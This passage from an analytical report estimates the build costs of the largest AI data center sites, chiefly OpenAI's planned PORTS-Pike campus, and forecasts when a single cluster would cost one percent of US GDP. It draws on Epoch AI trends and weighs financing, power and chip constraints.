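The news outlet The Information published the best-known cost estimate for PORTS-Pike on June 9, 2026, two months before OpenAI signed the lease. It reported that the campus could cost at least $500 billion to build at current prices for chips, labor, power and other inputs. *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (The News International, 2026) relays the estimate. OpenAI gave no cost when it announced the lease (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

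Several other large figures for the project measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| At least $500 billion | A press estimate of the cost of building the whole campus |
| $430 billion | Future revenue from SB Energy's data center leases, at all its contracted sites |
| $173 billion | SB Energy's planned capital spending on those data centers, without servers or chips |
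| $150–200 billion | Nvidia's revenue from filling the first 4.25 IT-GW once |
| $105 billion | The most Nvidia could have to pay under its guarantee |
| $33 billion | The gas plants |
| $4.2 billion | New transmission |

The $430 billion lease backlog is mostly rent that tenants would pay over many years, and it is close to one percent of projected 2032 GDP only by coincidence. PORTS-Pike accounts for 8.0 of SB Energy's 8.8 contracted IT-GW, so the site's share of the backlog is about $390 billion. Spread over 20 years, that comes to nearly $20 billion a year once the whole site is open.

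SB Energy's capital spending is a better guide to the cost of construction. Spending $173 billion on 8.8 IT-GW works out to nearly $20 billion per IT-GW for everything except the computing hardware, well above Epoch AI's $14 billion. The difference could come from higher construction prices, interest during construction or a share of the transmission costs. At that level of spending, rent would bring in about 12 cents a year for each dollar spent, close to the 13 cents Epoch allows for a facility's yearly cost. So the backlog and the spending estimate are at least consistent with each other.

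At that rate, PORTS-Pike's buildings, power and cooling equipment would cost about $157 billion. Nvidia's revenue estimate for the first 4.25 IT-GW implies $35 billion to $47 billion of Nvidia equipment per IT-GW, or $282 billion to $376 billion for all eight IT-GW. The total would be roughly $440 billion to $530 billion, or $470 billion to $570 billion with the gas plants, so "at least $500 billion" is a plausible price for the campus with one full set of chips and its power supply.

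This calculation could count some cables or cooling parts twice, because SB Energy builds everything up to the rack and Nvidia sells complete racks. Both companies' totals also depend on forecasts of prices several years away.

OpenAI's yearly bill would be much larger than its rent. At Epoch's factor of 24 cents a year for each dollar of servers and networking, the hardware would cost $68 billion to $90 billion a year. With rent and electricity, the total would be roughly $90 billion to $115 billion a year. According to Hong, Nvidia said OpenAI would need to reinvest future revenue to fund its buildout.

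### PORTS-Pike against one percent of GDP

If nominal GDP grows 4 to 5 percent a year, the 2032 threshold will be $418 billion to $443 billion. The next table compares that range with the cost of the site's equipment, in billions of dollars. It excludes the gas plants because neither SB Energy nor OpenAI would own them.

| Basis | Cost per IT-GW | First 4.25 IT-GW | All 8 IT-GW | All 8 against the 2032 threshold |
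|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Blackwell | 35 | 149 | 280 | Below |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | 47 | 200 | 376 | Below |
| Middle value, Vera Rubin | 55 | 234 | 440 | About equal |
| Nvidia, August 2026 | 50–60 | 213–255 | 400–480 | Below or above |
| SB Energy's spending plus Nvidia's revenue | 55–67 | 234–284 | 440–530 | About equal or above |

The first 4.25 IT-GW would cost less than one percent of US GDP in every row. Even at $67 billion per IT-GW, its cost would be below today's threshold of $331 billion, and the threshold will probably be close to $400 billion in 2030, when those buildings are due to be finished.

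For the complete site to cost one percent of GDP in 2032, each IT-GW would have to cost between $52 billion and $55 billion, or about $59 billion if nominal GDP keeps growing at 6 percent, as it did over the past year. Finishing in 2033 would raise the required cost per IT-GW by about $2 billion to $3 billion.

The Blackwell price is out of date for a site that opens in 2028. Foxconn's estimate is more relevant, but it may be per gigawatt of facility power, which would make it about $56 billion per IT-GW. The figures from SB Energy and Nvidia are specific to this project and start at about $55 billion. So if OpenAI fills all eight gigawatts with Nvidia equipment by 2032, the site will more likely than not reach one percent of GDP, though perhaps only when the last buildings open.

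Including the gas plants makes the result less sensitive to hardware prices. At $55 billion per IT-GW, the site and its $33 billion of plants would cost $473 billion, slightly above the 2032 threshold even if GDP grows 6 percent a year. At Foxconn's figure of $47 billion, taken as a cost per IT-GW, the total would still fall just short, at $409 billion.

Most of the chips that OpenAI installs in 2028 could still be in use when the last buildings open in 2032, since they would be only four years old. Nvidia expects several rounds of upgrades during the 20-year lease. Four full sets of chips would cost $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion at today's prices, but the site would hold only one set at a time.

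### Other plans of five gigawatts or more

The other plans are smaller than PORTS-Pike or have no announced customer for most of their capacity. All the gigawatt figures in this table except PORTS-Pike's may include cooling.

| Site | Announced size | Under construction or first phase | Dates | Stated cost | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | 8 IT-GW | Land clearing; first phase of 0.8 IT-GW | 2028–2032 | None from OpenAI; press estimate of at least $500 billion | OpenAI |
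| Hyperion, Louisiana | 5 GW | 2 GW first phase | First phase by 2030 | $27 billion for buildings and infrastructure, as of 2025 | Meta |
| UAE–US AI campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | 1 GW (Stargate UAE) | First 0.2 GW planned for 2026 | None for the full campus | OpenAI and partners for 1 GW |
| Fermi America, Texas | 11 GW | First 1 GW | Originally planned for 2026 | None for the full site | None at its 2025 listing |
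| Tallgrass and Crusoe, Wyoming | 10 GW | 1.8 GW first phase | No completion date at announcement | None at announcement | Not named at announcement |

Hyperion is the strongest of these plans, because Meta is both the developer and the customer and has already started building. Meta designed it for five gigawatts, with a first phase of two gigawatts due by 2030, according to Quartz (2026). Entergy's 5.2 gigawatts of gas plants nearly match the announced size, so the five-gigawatt figure probably refers to facility power. In that case the site would have about 3.6 to 4.5 IT-GW and cost $200 billion to $250 billion, at $55 billion per IT-GW.

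Meta's $27 billion is much smaller because it excludes chips. It comes from a joint venture that Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced in October 2025 to pay for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Even if the full design provided 5 IT-GW and each cost $62 billion, the highest Vera Rubin estimate, the site would cost $310 billion, which is below one percent of US GDP.

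G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. They announced it in May 2025 as a one-gigawatt cluster inside a planned five-gigawatt campus. The cluster would cost at most about a fifth of the current threshold. The rest of the campus could go to other customers, so the campus is not planned as a single five-gigawatt cluster.

The capacities proposed in Texas and Wyoming reflect the power developers hope to provide more than the computing customers have ordered. Fermi America, co-founded by former US energy secretary Rick Perry, announced an 11-gigawatt site near Amarillo, Texas, in 2025. Latitude Media noted that the company had no revenue and no customers when it filed for a stock-market listing that September. In July 2025, the pipeline company Tallgrass and the data center developer Crusoe announced a 1.8-gigawatt site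 near Cheyenne, Wyoming, which they described as expandable to 10 gigawatts. Joule Capital Partners announced a campus in Utah the same year, but at four gigawatts it is too small for the table.

Either of the two larger proposals could pass the threshold if a customer used its full capacity. Eleven gigawatts of facility power would support about 8.5 GW of IT load, which would cost $465 billion at $55 billion per gigawatt. But nobody has to pay for the later phases until a customer wants them, and a developer can announce a high maximum capacity at little cost.

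Totals for a whole program can also be mistaken for plans for a single site. OpenAI's Stargate program had about seven gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of more than $400 billion, toward a target of 10 gigawatts, according to Quartz. That sum exceeds one percent of GDP, but it covers several sites. Nvidia's possible $600 billion of sales to OpenAI through 2030 covers about 16 gigawatts, and PORTS-Pike would provide only half of that capacity.

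When OpenAI first pitched five-gigawatt sites to the US government in 2024, one site was expected to cost about $100 billion, or $20 billion per gigawatt. That was about a third of one percent of US GDP at the time. The estimate was probably too low even for the chips then on sale. In November 2025, Huang put Nvidia's part of a gigawatt of Hopper capacity at $20 billion to $25 billion, before any spending on buildings or cooling. At today's middle estimate, five IT-GW would cost $275 billion.

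## When the largest cluster would cost one percent of GDP

The largest AI site running today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has equipment worth about $47 billion, or 14 percent of the current one-percent-of-GDP threshold. If the cost of the largest site keeps nearly doubling every year, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it will reach the threshold in early 2030. Construction plans point to 2031 or later, because no site where buildings are going up would have even half the gigawatts needed.

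### The largest sites, running and planned

In early November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first among running sites, with 1.04 IT-GW. Amazon owns this Indiana site and Anthropic uses it. Colossus 2 had 0.95 IT-GW, and Abilene, an Oracle site in Texas that serves OpenAI, had 0.82. By late November Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.25 IT-GW, which put it back in first place.

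Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion and that of Abilene at $31.2 billion. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the cost of the Colossus 2 site at $35.8 billion for 0.95 IT-GW. The site is now larger, and at the same cost per gigawatt it would have cost about $47 billion.

Costs in billions of dollars:

| Site | Owner | IT-GW now | Cost now | IT-GW planned | Cost when complete | Expected completion |
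|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1.25 | 47 | 1.53 | 58 | Early 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1.04 | 39 | 1.93 | 73 | Early 2028 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 0.82 | 31 | 0.82 | 31 | Complete |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 0.37 | 14 | 2.26 | 86 | Mid-2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | – | – | 1.75 | 66 | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 0 | 2.06 | 78 | Late 2029 |

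The New Mexico cost is the site's power multiplied by the other sites' cost per gigawatt. The Hyperion figures come from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, which in late November raised the planned size from 1.63 IT-GW and moved the completion date from 2028 to the end of 2029.

Every site in the table is listed at about $38 billion per IT-GW, whether it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips or Nvidia's B300s. Epoch seems to apply one average price to all sites. That price probably overstates what Amazon paid for New Carlisle, since Amazon designs its own chips, and understates the cost of sites that will open with Vera Rubin chips.

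Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that the nine buildings due in May 2028 will have nearly twice as much computing power per gigawatt as the first two. This implies newer chips, but the projection keeps the cost per gigawatt the same. If the nine buildings cost $55 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the whole site would cost about $112 billion instead of $86 billion. That is about 0.3 percent of projected 2028 GDP and close to Epoch's 2025 estimate that the site would cost $100 billion or more.

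These costs are for whole sites, and the largest single cluster may be smaller than a site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so its chips work on separate jobs at least some of the time. A company could also link several sites into one cluster. Epoch AI notes that this is uncommon today, though developers have done it at smaller scales. Even if Microsoft ran Fairwater Wisconsin and its sister site in Atlanta as one cluster, they would have only about 2.9 IT-GW in 2028.

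### How fast the record has grown

In June 2026, Epoch AI measured how fast computing power at the largest site was growing. It counted each time a site set a new record, beginning in August 2024, when the first Colossus site opened. That gave ten observations, from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of computing power over time and found that computing power grew by a factor of 3.3 a year.

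The line is fitted to only ten observations, each with its own error. The researchers expect their estimate of a record site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80 percent of the time, and their estimate of its opening date to be within three months. To see how much these errors matter, they randomly altered the data a thousand times, each time identifying the record-holders again and refitting the line. Ninety percent of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1.

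Epoch also found no site that would have meaningfully more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and then Hyperion to bring the record back to the trend around the start of 2028.

Colossus 2 has since filled part of the gap, growing from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June to nearly 1.5 million in late November, almost exactly on trend. But the return to trend in 2028 now looks less likely. On October 30, Epoch cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. By May 2028, the trend would require about 8 million at one site, but Fairwater Wisconsin should have 4.5 million.

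Electrical power is a better guide to cost than computing power, because chips improve. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at one site had grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7. This is consistent with the other study's finding that computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, since 3.3 divided by 2.3 is about 1.4, which matches the yearly improvement in energy efficiency.

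The power study also compared the trend with five sites that should set records by May 2028. The two due by early 2027 are roughly on the trend, but the three due in 2028 each have about half the power expected from it. When the researchers fitted two joined lines to the past and projected records together, power grew only 1.5-fold a year after the break. They consider this weak evidence of a slowdown because it is based on only six past records and five projected ones. In some of their simulations with altered data, past growth was slow enough that all five sites would be on trend.

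I would give the slowdown more weight than that for dates up to 2028, because a site of several gigawatts that opens by then should already be visible in satellite or aerial images. The slowdown is much weaker evidence about 2030 or 2032.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers a longer period and measures cost directly. Its dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Among the 57 that ranked in the world's ten fastest when they opened, hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 2.1) and power grew 2.0-fold. Over that period the record holder went from Summit, a US government machine that cost about $200 million, to the first Colossus, which cost $7 billion.

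Where owners had not published a cost, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by public prices and added an allowance for other hardware. They expect these estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90 percent of cases. That margin is wide for a single machine but matters less when calculating a growth rate across a 35-fold increase.

The paper extends these trends to June 2030, when the leading system would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of facility power. The building, cooling and power equipment would add about $90 billion. The total of $290 billion in 2025 dollars would be about $330 billion in 2030 dollars, assuming inflation of 2.5 percent a year. That is below one percent of projected GDP, $398 billion, but the cost would reach that threshold by late 2030 if the trend continued.

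### A formula for the date

Suppose the largest site costs *C* today, and the record cost grows by a factor *g* each year. The threshold is *T* and grows by a factor *n*. After *t* years, the record cost is C × gᵗ and the threshold is T × nᵗ. They are equal when (g ÷ n)ᵗ = T ÷ C, so:

years = ln(threshold ÷ present cost) ÷ ln(cost growth factor ÷ GDP growth factor)

The largest site cost about $35 billion in mid-2026, and one percent of GDP is roughly $300 billion. If the site cost grows 1.9-fold a year and GDP grows 5 percent, the largest site will reach one percent of GDP in ln(300/35) / ln(1.9/1.05) = 2.15 / 0.59 = 3.6 years, or early 2030. If the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, it will take 2.6 years, or until early 2029. The 2.4 comes from dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power by 1.4 to account for better efficiency.

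The next table uses current values, with a threshold of $331 billion, 5 percent GDP growth and a start in December 2026. Its second column begins with the $47 billion that Colossus 2 has cost on Epoch's basis. The third begins with $69 billion, which is the cost of the same 1.25 IT-GW at $55 billion per IT-GW, because a much larger site would consist mostly of newer hardware. The last column begins with Fairwater Wisconsin in May 2028, with a cost of $112 billion and a threshold of $360 billion.

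| Yearly growth in cost | From $47 billion today | From $69 billion today | From $112 billion in May 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | Spring 2029 | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 2.3-fold | Mid-2029 | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 1.9-fold | Early 2030 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.5-fold | Mid-2032 | Spring 2031 | Mid-2031 |
| 1.3-fold | Early 2036 | Spring 2034 | Late 2033 |

The last column is the most informative because it starts from the expected shortfall in 2028. With fast growth after that, the largest cluster would still reach one percent of GDP before 2031, but builders would have to speed up again right after the slowdown their own plans imply.

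The growth rate has by far the largest effect on the timing. From a starting cost of $47 billion, slowing growth from 1.9-fold to 1.5-fold a year delays the crossing by more than two years, and slowing it further to 1.3-fold adds nearly four more. At 10 percent growth a year, the crossing would take about 42 years. If the cost of the largest site grew no faster than GDP, it would never reach one percent of GDP.

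Errors in the starting cost matter less. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. An error of that size in the starting cost would move the date by about seven months if costs grow 1.9-fold a year, and by about eleven months if they grow 1.5-fold. Assuming GDP growth of 4 or 6 percent instead of 5 would move the date by about two months in the 1.5-fold case.

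The 1.9-fold rows also compare costs that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* adjusts for inflation with a threshold that includes inflation. Putting both on the same basis would make the date less than two months earlier.

In reality, the record moves in jumps. New Carlisle jumped from 0.63 to 0.91 IT-GW in March 2026, when Epoch judged that another group of buildings had opened. A site near the threshold might cross it when one more building starts up, so the dates above are precise to within half a year at best.

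### How earlier forecasts have done

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a much faster forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the largest training cluster to grow about tenfold every two years, from a million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 100 million in 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost more than a trillion dollars, or about three times the current threshold, and use over 20 percent of US electricity production.

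The next table compares his forecast and the 2025 projection with the largest site now running and the largest that Epoch expects by mid-2028. Gigawatt figures are facility power, calculated for actual sites as 1.4 times IT power.

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW, tens of billions of dollars | 10 million, 10 GW, hundreds of billions | 100 million, 100 GW, over $1 trillion |
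| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, hardware cost only | 0.5 million, 0.6 GW, $14 billion | 3 million, 2 GW, $50 billion | 20 million, 9 GW, $200 billion |
| Running or planned | Colossus 2: 1.5 million, 1.7 GW, $47 billion | Fairwater Wisconsin: 4.5 million, 3.2 GW, $86–112 billion | – |

Aschenbrenner was right about 2026. Colossus 2 has more computing power than he forecast, and its cost is well within his range. His growth rate has also been accurate so far. He forecast tenfold growth every two years, which is 3.2-fold a year and almost the same as the 3.3-fold that Epoch later measured.

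His forecast for 2028 will probably be too high. Fairwater Wisconsin would have a bit less than half of the 10 million H100-equivalents he forecast, and only a third of the 10 gigawatts. His power forecast is further off because he assumed about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, while chips have been getting more efficient. That error would also tend to inflate his cost estimates.

His 2030 cluster looks out of reach because it would need five times the 20.4 gigawatts of facility power that all 99 sites in Epoch's dataset have today combined.

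The 2025 projection in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* has been too low so far. By June 2026, Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 1.3 gigawatts of facility power and about $24 billion of hardware, assuming hardware was 68 percent of the total cost. The paper had projected roughly those values for June 2027, a year later. Fairwater Wisconsin would be only three to nine months ahead of the projection, with hardware costing between $58 billion and $80 billion, depending on the price of the newer chips.

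The projection for 2030 also assumes cheap hardware, at about $22 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At today's Vera Rubin prices, a site with 9 gigawatts of facility power would cost about $380 billion, close to the threshold for that year. So if the power trend held until 2030, the largest cluster would probably cost about one percent of GDP. The researchers doubted the trend would hold because they expected a site of that size to face severe problems with permits and equipment supply. They thought companies might spread training across several sites instead.

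EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A single site drawing that much power would cost roughly $170 billion to $680 billion at $55 billion per IT-GW. The threshold is in the middle of that range, but the forecast is for a training run, which several sites could share.

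### What construction times allow

Extrapolating from a growth rate can give a date too early for anyone to finish building the cluster. At $55 billion per IT-GW, a site would need about 7 IT-GW to cross the threshold in early 2030. That is more than five times the capacity Colossus 2 has now, and the site would have to reach it in a little over three years.

Colossus 2 is the best example of fast construction. SpaceXAI began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. The first 0.24 IT-GW was running within eight months, and the site had 0.95 IT-GW after less than sixteen. During its fastest stretch, from October 2025 to June 2026, the site grew at about 1.1 IT-GW a year. At that pace, a 7 IT-GW site would take more than six years to build.

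New Carlisle was nearly as quick. Construction began in September 2024, and seven buildings were running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). The site passed 0.9 IT-GW after a year and a half. The next stage will take longer. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects 1.93 IT-GW in early 2028. Epoch AI also reports that satellite images from 2026 showed the land for buildings 19 to 32 cleared but without foundations.

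Other sites have been slower. Microsoft started clearing land for Fairwater Wisconsin in July 2023 and opened the first building in April 2026, almost three years later. If the rest opens on schedule, the whole site will take nearly five years. Meta broke ground at Hyperion in December 2024 and should have about 2 IT-GW there five years later. Meta has no date for the full five gigawatts, according to Quartz (2026).

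In 2025, Epoch AI found that large US sites needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power. It dates the start from the first land clearing in satellite images or from local permits. It usually assumes that a building opens 150 days after the roof is finished, which gives crews time to install racks and networks, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

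Those estimates have often slipped. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would have 3.3 gigawatts of facility power by late 2027, in four large buildings. Microsoft has since replaced part of that design with nine smaller buildings, and the site is now expected to reach about the same power in May 2028. At Abilene, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved the date for the last two buildings from July to November 2026, and they opened that month. Delays of four to six months are minor for a site in 2032, but they are about a fifth of the time left before the earliest dates in the formula's table.

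Constructing many buildings in parallel is the main way to add capacity faster than Colossus 2 did. Microsoft's nine new buildings in Wisconsin should together add 1.5 IT-GW after an assumed two years of work. A company that wanted 7 IT-GW by early 2030 could in principle start about 40 buildings of that size by the end of 2027 and finish them all at the same time. It would need enough land, workers and electricity for all of them at once, and no developer has announced such a plan.

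In a somewhat more realistic fast case, a new site opens its first building in early 2028 and then adds 2.2 IT-GW a year, twice the best pace of Colossus 2. At $55 billion per IT-GW, it would cross the threshold in mid-2031, with about 7.5 IT-GW. At the same price, PORTS-Pike, with a planned pace of 1.8 IT-GW a year after 2028, would cross it in 2032, if at all.

Outsiders probably haven't missed a larger site that is already under construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the dataset covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, so many sites are missing. But Epoch's researchers looked for the largest sites first, and most of the missing ones are probably small or medium-sized. A 7 IT-GW site would have almost half as much IT power as the dataset's 99 sites combined, which have 15.7 gigawatts. It would also need permits and power plants on a scale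 that neighbors and local newspapers would notice. A hidden site is more plausible outside the United States than in Ohio or Texas, but its owner would still have to buy the chips, and analysts closely follow chip suppliers' sales.

An expansion of a known site is a more likely surprise. Colossus 2 gained 0.3 IT-GW in November, about three months before Epoch expected its next building to open. Hyperion's planned size is well above Epoch's current projection. But expanding a site to 7 IT-GW would also take years, and the company would have to start soon to finish before 2031.

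### Dates by method

The dates before 2030 all come from extending past growth, and construction times make them very unlikely. A crossing in 2030 would require a huge project to start almost immediately. The first crossing is therefore most likely between 2031 and 2033, provided companies keep raising their spending on single sites. Going from Colossus 2 today to a finished PORTS-Pike at the end of 2032 would mean cost growing about 1.45-fold a year, close to the 1.5-fold growth in power Epoch found when it included the planned sites.

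Even the latest date in the table is before the 2040s, when a single training run would reach one percent of GDP under Cotra's inputs.

| Method | Date of crossing | Compatible with construction times? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's growth rate, from $47 billion today | Late 2028 | No |
| Epoch's computing trend, adjusted for efficiency | Spring 2029 | No |
| Epoch's power trend, at a constant $38 billion per IT-GW | Mid-2029 | No |
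| 1.9-fold growth from $47 billion today | Early 2030 | Only with about 40 large buildings started by the end of 2027 |
| 1.9-fold growth from Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028 | Spring 2030 | Only with a similar effort |
| 2025 projection, continued past June 2030 | Late 2030 | Only with a similar effort |
| New site adding 2.2 IT-GW a year from early 2028 | Mid-2031 | Yes, at twice the best pace so far |
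| 1.5-fold growth from Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028 | Mid-2031 | Yes, at a similar pace |
| 1.5-fold growth from $47 billion today | Mid-2032 | Yes |
| PORTS-Pike on schedule, at $55 billion per IT-GW | 2032 | Yes |
| 1.3-fold growth from $47 billion today | Early 2036 | Yes |

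## What could delay or prevent a site of this size

For a cluster to reach one percent of US GDP between 2031 and 2033, someone would have to put more than $400 billion of equipment in one place. A few companies could raise that much, but the site would compete with their other projects for money, electricity and chips. Many voters also do not want a data center near them, and owners have good reasons to divide the spending among several sites.

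### Who could pay

A site at today's threshold of $331 billion would cost $55 billion a year if construction took six years and $83 billion a year if it took four. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, or about 2.2 percent of GDP. At that rate, they would spend the full cost of such a site every five or six months.

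The next table compares the cost of one site with each company's 2026 budget.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Share for one site built over six years | Share for one site built over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 25% | 38% |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 28% | 41% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 32% | 49% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 39% | 59% |

Amazon's budget also covers its retail business. In the third quarter, its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion.

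Budgets are still rising, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. The threshold will rise too, though more slowly. A site costing $430 billion in 2032 would require spending $72 billion to $108 billion a year.

Cash is tighter than these budgets suggest. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash they generate minus their capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) puts Amazon's figure for the year at minus $42.4 billion. If one of these companies added a threshold site to its current plans, it would have to borrow much of the money. If it built the site in place of smaller ones, it might not need to spend more than it already does.

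Investors may object to spending on this scale. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $500 billion of market value in one day in October after reporting its results. Slow growth in its search business was part of the reason, so the fall doesn't reliably show how investors feel about construction. Microsoft's shares rose that week, although it also plans very large capital spending.

Google's contracts show how much a large company can commit to spending. At the end of September, it had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, nearly three times the threshold, and had $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. These commitments are spread over many years, suppliers and places.

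Companies can also get outside investors to pay for the buildings. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, so other investors cover about $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

Lenders to such projects want a tenant who is certain to pay. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that leases from the big cloud companies have been critical to project financing for neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing. Most of those leases run for five years, much less than the life of the assets.

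The mismatch would be expensive at a threshold site. Suppose a lender finances the $84 billion of buildings, cooling and power equipment for 6 IT-GW at 8 percent interest. If the borrower pays 13 cents a year, including interest, for each dollar borrowed, it still owes 71 percent, or $59 billion, after five years. The lender then needs the tenant to renew or another tenant to want 6 IT-GW in the same place. That is why PORTS-Pike has a 20-year lease and a guarantee from Nvidia.

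An AI developer could be the tenant if it had enough revenue. At $12 billion per IT-GW, a 6 IT-GW cluster of Vera Rubin hardware costs about $72 billion a year, so a developer willing to spend half its revenue on one site would need $144 billion a year. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in mid-2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $50 billion, according to 张, in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*. The required revenue is nearly three times that figure, but if revenue keeps growing as fast as it has been, a developer could reach it well before 2031.

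Amazon, Google and Microsoft could therefore own a threshold site if they concentrated their spending, and so could Meta, with more difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic would need other companies' credit. All of this depends on AI revenue continuing to grow. If that growth stalled for several years, investors would have little reason to finance a site several times larger than any now running.

### Electricity for 7 to 10 gigawatts

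A threshold site would need about 7.8 gigawatts at peak today and about 10 in 2032. Few places have that much spare power.

李's *SemiAnalysis：美国电网容量2027年或转负* summarizes an estimate that the US grid gains only about 15 gigawatts of firm capacity a year. Firm capacity is the power a source can reliably supply when the grid is under most strain, so a solar farm adds far less than its rated output. A 7.8-gigawatt site would use more than half of the country's yearly gain. SemiAnalysis expects the grid's spare capacity for large new customers to run out around 2027.

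New transmission lines take five to ten years to plan, permit and switch on, according to Quartz, while a large data center takes 18 to 36 months. Some utilities have promised developers several hundred megawatts for 2027, then moved the date to 2029 or later.

Developers can avoid much of this by generating power on site, but large gas turbines also have long queues:

| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy |
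|---|---|---|
| Backlog, mid-2026 | 116 GW | 69 GW |
| Wait for a new order | Reservations for 2031 | Three years or more |

The GE Vernova figures come from Martucci (2026), *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, and the Siemens Energy figures from Penrod (2026), *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. Siemens Energy shipped 6 gigawatts of turbines in the quarter that ended in June and took orders for 15, so its backlog was growing. Ten gigawatts is about five months of Siemens Energy's shipments at that rate, or about 5 percent of the two companies' combined backlog. The factories can make enough turbines for one very large site, but a developer without a reservation may not get them until 2030 or 2031.

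Transformers add a similar wait. Large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the units that raise a generator's output to transmission voltage take 144. Siemens plans to increase its transformer production capacity by 50 percent by 2030.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, argue that developers have got around the turbine shortage far more easily than many people feared. They point to suppliers such as Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and Wärtsilä, which makes engines. They expect on-site power to serve well over half of new US data centers from 2028, and the market for the equipment to pass 50 gigawatts a year by 2029. A site that installed 10 gigawatts over four years would need an average of 2.5 gigawatts a year, about 5 percent of that market.

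Small generators are harder to use at this scale. SpaceX's proposed data center at Starbase in Texas includes a gas plant with 35 turbines that would produce about 750 megawatts (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). A site that needed 7.8 gigawatts would need more than 360 turbines of that size and air permits for all of them.

It would also need fuel. Generating a steady 7.8 gigawatts in efficient plants would burn roughly 1.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a little over one percent of US consumption. Only sites close to major pipelines could get that much gas without a long new pipeline.

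Developers can afford to pay extra for speed, since gas plants for the whole site would add only about 6 or 7 percent to its cost. They could also install the generators in stages, as each group of buildings opens. The need for power restricts where a threshold site can go and how soon it can open, but it probably does not rule one out.

### Chips and memory

One site would take only a small share of the world's chips. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect data centers worldwide to gain more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. A site that added 2 IT-GW a year would take about 4 percent of that. Even filling 8 IT-GW in a single year would take only about 16 percent.

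The site's share is higher when measured against Nvidia's sales. A 6 IT-GW site would need about $240 billion of Nvidia equipment, or $60 billion a year if bought over four years. Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter was $115.8 billion, so the site would account for about 13 percent of its sales at that pace. If sales grew by 70 percent, the share would fall below 8 percent.

The owner would still have to outbid other customers for chips and memory. The SemiAnalysis team thinks chips could replace data centers as the industry's main shortage, and Patel expects memory to stay scarce for several years. He said in mid-2026 that memory prices had quadrupled and could double or triple again.

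Higher memory prices would cause a site to reach one percent of GDP sooner and with fewer gigawatts. If the roughly $2 million of memory in a Vera Rubin rack doubled in price and Nvidia passed on exactly the extra cost, a gigawatt would cost about $8.5 billion more, and one percent of today's GDP would buy 5.2 IT-GW instead of 6.

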